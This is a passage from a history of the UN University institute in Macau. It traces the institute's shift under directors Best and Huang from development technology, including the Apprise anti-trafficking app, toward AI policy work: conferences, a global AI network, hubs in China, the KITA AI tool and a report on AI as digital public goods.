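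Headquarters was most likely finishing a change that Haddawy had begun. The institute had adopted a mission in development in 2010, but it kept the name of a software institute and many of the same senior staff. By 2014 most of those staff had left or were leaving, and UNU could start again with a director whose whole career was in the new field.

### Best starts again

Michael Best began working on computing for development before most universities taught it. He trained as a computer scientist in Los Angeles and at MIT, led a group on "eDevelopment" at the MIT Media Lab, and directed Media Lab Asia in India. At Georgia Tech he held a joint post in international affairs and computing and ran a laboratory on technology and development. He also co-founded a journal in the field. His research included the use of technology in reconciliation after conflicts. Georgia Tech's *Best to Spearhead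 United Nations University Institute* (2015) describes his project to monitor social media during African elections so that people could respond quickly to reports of fraud, intimidation and violence.

Best planned to teach in the United States until the end of the spring 2015 semester and then move to Macau. Only one other member of staff was in place, so he was freer to choose his staff than any director since Bjørner. But he lacked Bjørner's network of colleagues with a shared method, and he built a different kind of institute.

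He planned three labs, on peace, gender and small data (data on the scale of a person or a community). By 2017 the institute's projects included technology for peacekeeping, the digital gender gap and migrants' use of technology. In his farewell interview with the United Nations University, he said he had wanted about two thirds of the institute's effort to go into research and one third into policy, and that it had broadly achieved this, but he did not say how he measured it.

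Best gave his researchers a good deal of freedom. Hannah Thinyane, a computer scientist who arrived in 2016, told Jesus that she could develop "a whole research space" in whatever she wanted, as long as it involved digital technology and sustainable development. She chose migrant workers, and her group, Migrant Tech, became one of the institute's main activities.

The institute also led the research group of EQUALS, an international partnership on gender equality in digital technology. Araba Sey, a researcher at the institute, led the drafting of the group's first report, which covered the evidence on women's access to digital technology, their digital skills and their place in the industry's leadership. Jingbo Huang, Best's successor, says that many other UN publications have referred to the report. This review of evidence for policymakers shows how far the institute had moved from writing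 software and proving it correct.

### Apprise

Thinyane's best-known project produced Apprise, a phone app that helps inspectors and charity workers recognise victims of trafficking or forced labour. The team began by consulting people who worked against trafficking in Thailand, including police, charities and survivors. The Mekong Club, a Hong Kong organisation that works with companies against modern slavery, helped arrange more than 30 consultations.

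These showed why a first interview with a worker often fails. An employer or a fellow worker may be listening, and the inspector may not speak the worker's language. Many inspectors also lack training in recognizing trafficking, and workers may not trust them.

Apprise tries to deal with each of these problems.

1. The inspector gives the worker a phone and headphones, and the worker chooses a language. Minority languages are included because many workers speak nothing else well.
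2. The app plays a series of questions that need only a yes or a no, so bystanders do not hear what the worker is being asked.
3. If the answers suggest exploitation, the app tells the worker so and asks whether he or she wants help to leave.
4. The inspector sees which signs of exploitation the answers point to, with advice on what to do next. In an extreme case, this may be to take the worker to a shelter at once.

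The third step was important to Thinyane, who wanted workers to understand their own situation and decide for themselves. The step also means the app does not determine whether someone is a victim, but gives the inspector a reason to look further and the worker a safer way to ask for help.

Thailand's labour ministry and navy piloted Apprise at the centres where officials inspect fishing boats entering and leaving port. Thinyane does not report how many workers they screened, how many victims they found, or how many they missed, so her account does not show whether the app worked better than an ordinary interview. That comparison matters because a worker who fears an employer may give false answers to an app as well as to an inspector, and an inspector who trusts the app might then let the worker leave.

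The evidence that people found Apprise useful is better. Thinyane says that the International Organization for Migration, which paid for part of the research, still uses it. The team made a second version for factories and other workplaces. It combines the answers of all the workers at a site so that an employer cannot tell who complained. The Mekong Club and the company Diginex, where Thinyane now works, maintain this version. In September 2019, UNU Macau's *Our Latest Updates* reported that the project had contributed to a report by the UN's special rapporteur on contemporary slavery, which is the kind of link between research and policy that Best had wanted.

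The project also included research on whether AI could help officials quickly decide which cases to handle first. AI thus entered the institute's work through a project on migrant workers, under a director who was not an AI specialist. Thinyane concluded from these years that "it's never just a technology problem", as she told Jesus. Janowski's team had learned much the same from the agencies in Macau.

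Best acknowledged that he had never started a planned series of public talks, which he hoped would begin in early 2019. He had also worked since his arrival to get the laboratory space in the institute's building renovated with money from the Macao Foundation, but the renovation had not begun when he gave his farewell interview.

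## How did the institute come to work on AI under Jingbo Huang?

Jingbo Huang, who has led the institute since 2018, is the first director who did not come from research in computing or mathematics. She studied economics and French at Peking University, then earned master's degrees in French instruction at Indiana University and in arts administration in Grenoble. Her doctorate, from Columbia University, is in communication, computing and technology in education. According to United Nations University, she has worked in the UN system for 25 years, most of them before she came to Macau.

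Bjørner and Best each brought a field of research and hired people to work in it, whereas Huang brought knowledge of the UN. She told Jesus that the mission was to "bring human/UN values into digital technology" and to make sure that everyone has a say, especially vulnerable people. That mission would suit almost any digital subject. Pastorin (2026), in *UNU Macau continues to foster youth innovation, training*, quotes a shorter version from March 2026: "We're the convener."

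### Gender came first

The earliest AI projects in the anniversary booklet date from 2022. One, with ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, was about gender and AI policy in Southeast Asia. Another was about what AI meant for the UN's agenda on women, peace and security, which aims to protect women in conflicts and involve them in making peace. The institute had studied the digital gender gap since Best's time, so AI was a new topic for an existing group of researchers.

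AI was still a minor topic a year later. The booklet, published in 2023, has eleven interviews about current work, and only two have AI in their titles. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs spoke about AI and gender, and Arthit Suriyawongkul about making AI systems accountable. The other interviews cover subjects such as migrant workers, urban health, children in adversity and preparing for pandemics.

On 21 May 2024 UNU Macau announced research on how AI and cybersecurity affect women, peace and security in Southeast Asia. The research combined two lines of work from 2022, the one on AI and another on how well women's organisations and women human rights defenders in the region could withstand online attacks. The institute had already held a course in March 2024 for people who would go on to train gender equality advocates in digital security. In June 2025 it published training manuals on AI and cybersecurity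 for the same women's organisations and defenders. It is not known how many organisations have used the manuals.

### Conferences and a network

The institute held UNU's first AI conference on 25 April 2024 at the Macau Tower. More than 120 speakers came from over 30 countries and regions, according to Pastorin (2024) in *UNU hosts its first AI conference in Macau*. A report on policy directions followed in July.

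The second conference, on 24 October 2025, was larger. Pastorin (2025), in *UNU Macau AI Conference 2025 draws over 500 global participants*, describes 30 sessions in one day, which the organisers chose from nearly 300 submissions. Galaxy Entertainment Group, a Macau casino company, sponsored the event. With more than 150 speakers and about 500 participants, the programme must have been broad rather than deep.

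The third conference, on 25 and 26 November 2026, was about AI and education, a subject closer to Huang's doctorate than anything the institute had done before. She is preparing a book on AI in higher education. The conference included the final of a youth competition, which drew 314 applications from 128 countries and regions, according to UNU Macau's *Four Youth Teams Recognised at the AI for SDGs*. A Kenyan entrant won a prize for an animated figure that teaches Deaf students in Kenyan Sign Language. A team from Macau won another for a virtual chemistry laboratory that works offline.

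Between conferences, this work continues mainly through the UNU Global AI Network, which Huang founded and UNU launched in May 2024. Universities, companies, governments, charities and international organisations can join. Members pledge to follow UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and those joining from 2026 pay a fee. According to UNU Macau's *UNU Global AI Network*, the network's purpose was to put into effect the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation. But UN members adopted the Compact only in September 2024, four months after the launch, so at first the network can only have been preparing for it.

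By August 2026 the network had 131 members in 37 countries, 71% of them from the Global South, according to UNU's *United Nations University Global AI Network* (2026). UNU does not define the term there, and the percentage depends a good deal on whether it includes China. UNU Macau's *UNU Global AI Network Members* lists several Chinese academic members, including Zhejiang University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The network's advisory board has one co-chair from Shanghai and one from the National Open University of Nigeria.

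The network's products include a lecture series, a blog, an annual report and a joint study, *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance*. Members can also propose volumes for a series on AI and sustainable development that UNU publishes with Springer. Huang coordinates the series and the institute provides its secretariat.

Almost all the figures for the conferences and the network come from UNU, and the newspaper reports mostly repeat them. The figures show that the institute can attract people, as a convener must, but not that any government changed a policy as a result. No independent assessment of the institute's AI work has been found.

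### The hubs

In April 2026 the institute announced two UNU Hubs in mainland China. A UNU Hub is a formal partnership in which a university hosts research, training and outreach on a subject of interest to the UN. *UNU Macau launches 2 hubs in Chinese mainland* (Pastorin, 2026) reports that the hub at Tsinghua University in Beijing will work on monitoring AI risks, evaluating AI ethically and designing inclusive rules for it. The hub at East China Normal University in Shanghai will study AI in finance, including risk analysis and the simulation of economic policies.

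East China Normal also has links to the institute's early work on formal methods, but there is no sign that UNU chose it for that reason.

According to UNU Macau's *United Nations University and Tsinghua University Launch the UNU Hub* (2026), the partners plan joint studies, internships and a dual master's degree. The Macau institute will also coordinate the work of UNU's hubs in China, which include one on humanitarian technology that opened in Hong Kong in 2025. In July 2026 the institute announced another partnership, with China Agricultural University and the technology company Tencent, to teach AI skills in the Global South.

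The hubs are too new to judge by their results. Neither of the two announced in April is known to have published research yet, and the clearest product so far is an agreement with East China Normal University on student internships.

### KITA AI

The institute has also begun to build its own AI tools. It developed KITA AI with the national programme AI Singapore and the University of Pretoria to help officials think through a policy before they decide on it. "Kita" is the Indonesian word for a "we" that includes the person being spoken to.

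Suppose a ministry wants to close a coal-fired power station. An official types in the proposal, and the system gathers local data and sources. It then creates a set of AI agents, each a language model playing the part of a stakeholder, such as a miner, the power company or a family living downwind. The agents make proposals, cite sources and challenge each other's arguments. Another part of the system simulates the likely effects. The official receives a report that assesses the options against the SDGs and local ethical frameworks, for example by showing where faster growth would raise emissions.

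UNU Macau's *KITA AI* states that people still make the decision. Officials can see the sources and the whole debate, and can change their inputs. This makes the tool more useful than a chatbot's one-paragraph summary, because an official who disagrees with the result can find the argument that produced it.

The claim that KITA AI can include everyone is doubtful. An agent can represent a group only as well as its training data and sources describe it, and the vulnerable people Huang most wants to hear from are often the people least written about. The teams behind eMacao and Apprise asked people directly. KITA AI could help an official decide whom to consult, but it would be a poor substitute for consulting them. The developers have included features for testing the system against historical cases, which is the right kind of check, but no test results have come to light.

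### When is an AI system a public good?

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), the institute's most substantial recent publication on AI, examines what it would take for an AI system to count as a "digital public good". The term covers open software, data, content and AI systems that help with the SDGs and meet a standard set by the UN-backed Digital Public Goods Alliance. The standard has nine requirements, including an open licence, respect for privacy and a design that avoids harm. At the start of 2026, the alliance's registry held 241 verified goods. As of 2025, the alliance had found no AI system that fully met the standard.

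The alliance had written its rules mainly for ordinary software, and AI differs in several ways. Developers often cannot say exactly where their training data came from, or have no right to publish it. Reading a model's code does not reveal how the model will behave. Most of the harm happens when somebody uses a model, long after its developers have released it.

The researchers began with an expert meeting in New York in July 2025 and a review of existing rules and studies. They then interviewed 20 specialists and surveyed 37 from government, companies, universities, charities and the UN system.

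Nine of the interviewees said AI needs a definition of its own, four said the existing one was enough, and seven wanted to add criteria for AI to the existing definition. Technical developers tended to want a separate definition, while some academics and campaigners warned against treating AI as a special case.

In the survey, respondents rated the importance of various qualities from 1 to 5. Every quality scored above 4, with free access without interference from a third party highest at 4.70 and being free of charge lowest at 4.03. Respondents from countries less prepared for AI cared more about cost, which can be a barrier even with an open model if a health ministry cannot pay for the computers to run it.

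Stinckwich and colleagues also found that ratings for "open-source" were negatively correlated with ratings for public benefit, which they take as a sign that maximum openness can conflict with safe and beneficial results. That may be true, but the survey is weak evidence for it. The correlation shows that respondents who valued one quality more tended to value the other less, not that the two conflict in AI systems. The sample is also small, and with 37 people, chance often produces correlations weaker than about 0.32.

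The interviews are better evidence because they contain arguments. Five of the 20 interviewees warned that people can remove the safeguards from an open model and use it for cyberattacks, weapons or misinformation. But one developer argued that open source works only because users never have to ask anyone's permission. Even a condition as mild as "don't break the law" would spoil this, because a careful user would have to ask the owner which country's law was meant.

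Stinckwich and colleagues' main recommendation is to measure openness with the Model Openness Framework, which lists 17 components of a model, such as its weights, training code and test data, and grades a release by how many of them are open. A hospital system that cannot publish patients' records could then still get credit for everything else. A working group convened by the alliance and UNICEF had instead recommended that model releases meet the AI test of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software. A system either passes or fails that test. The framework's weakness is that the researchers offer it only as a way to describe openness, so somebody still has to decide how open a release must be.

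They make nine other recommendations. Several follow from the finding about cost, including public access to computing power, training data in local languages, and the means for countries to test AI systems themselves. Others would require developers to set out who is responsible when something goes wrong and how people can seek redress.

The Asian Development Bank commissioned and paid for the study. The bank belongs to the alliance and intends to submit its own software for certification, so it has an interest in what the rules require. But the question was timely, because the alliance had planned to review its AI requirements in 2026. The report lists the UNU International Institute for Software Technology as its producer, so the 1992 name is still in official use alongside the newer one.

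### Does the institute work on AI safety?

The institute's AI work is about ethics, inclusion and public policy. It does not appear to do technical safety research, which involves testing whether advanced models behave as their developers intend and looking for ways to make them do so.

The clearest evidence is a 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Researcher*, in which UNU Macau sought someone who worked on AI. It listed ten possible areas of expertise, including the effects of AI on the SDGs, AI governance, bias and discrimination, gender, cultural differences, and peace and security. Agent-based modelling, which simulates many interacting individuals, is the most technical. None concerns testing or controlling the most capable models, although applicants could have offered other specialities.

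Some of the institute's work is less about safety than it sounds. The network's study of "AI safety governance" covers ethics, regulations and standards, and the Tsinghua hub's "risk monitoring" is part of a programme on ethics and governance. The public goods report discusses the misuse of open models, but the researchers asked experts about it and did not test any models. Leaving out technical work is reasonable for a small institute that advises governments, since it probably lacks the access and computing power to do such work on advanced models.

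### The heads of research

Serge Stinckwich led the institute's research from March 2020 to March 2026, for most of Huang's time as director. He is a computer scientist who specialised in agent-based modelling, and he had previously worked in a French research unit with partner universities in Cameroon, Morocco, Senegal and Vietnam. He has campaigned for open-source software since 1992, and the report on digital public goods fits his interests more closely than Huang's. He now works at UNU's office in Paris.

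His departure was probably routine, because UNU limits fixed-term academic appointments to a combined six years and he had served exactly six. The institute had advertised for a successor before he left, with applications due by 18 January 2026. UNU Macau's *Position Open* describes the job as leading the research team, raising money for it and helping the director with strategy.

No permanent successor has been announced. Jaimee Stuart, a psychologist who studies online safety and minorities, was acting head by April 2026 and was to coordinate the Tsinghua hub with Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University. By late November, United Nations University listed Georgina Curto Rex, a senior researcher and team leader under Stinckwich, as acting head of research and no longer listed Stuart at all. It is not known whether Curto Rex has also taken over the hub. The *UNU HUB* page of I-AIIG, the Tsinghua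 institute that hosts the hub, still names Stuart.

Turnover extended well beyond one post. UNU Macau's staff list, *People*, included nine researchers around the time of the 2025 conference, Stinckwich among them. Only Curto Rex was still on it in late November 2026. Six people wrote the public goods report, and only Farhan Latif was still listed then. Long-serving staff such as Zhiming Liu had kept the work on formal methods going as directors changed, but under the six-year limit a researcher on fixed-term appointments could not do the same for AI.

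The newest research is on tools like KITA AI. In September 2026, UNU Macau was recruiting two consultants to work under the acting head of research. One would help build a system in which people and AI debate a policy together. The other would work on an AI "coach" that teaches officials to ask language models better questions and to notice unsupported assumptions in the answers.

### The Rector's interest in AI

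Tshilidzi Marwala, Rector since March 2023, knows more about AI than Huang does. He has a doctorate in neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. In the July 2026 United Nations podcast episode *Use AI responsibly for a better world*, he advised people to use AI but "always doubt it".

The institute was already working on AI before Huang arrived, and its first projects on gender and AI date from the previous year. AI was not one of his stated priorities at first. In his message for the 2023 booklet, he gave three objectives: to raise UNU's profile, to expand its work in the Global South, and to do more teaching, research and policy work with partners. The network and the hubs nevertheless serve all three.

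Since then he has publicly backed work on AI. In UNU's *AI for Good*, he calls the use of AI and other new technologies to solve the biggest global challenges "the key question of our time". He signed the agreement for the Tsinghua hub and spoke to the finalists of the youth competition in November 2026. The Rector also appoints the institute's advisory board, whose newest member, Caroline Li, works on data analytics and biomedical engineering in London.

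Work on AI has also spread to other parts of UNU. In December 2025 the university signed agreements to set up a new institute for big data and AI, according to UNU's *Evidence-based Solutions for a Sustainable Future*, and it has opened a hub in London on AI, climate, governance and culture. The Macau institute held UNU's first AI conference and runs its AI network, but the new institute will soon work on AI as well.
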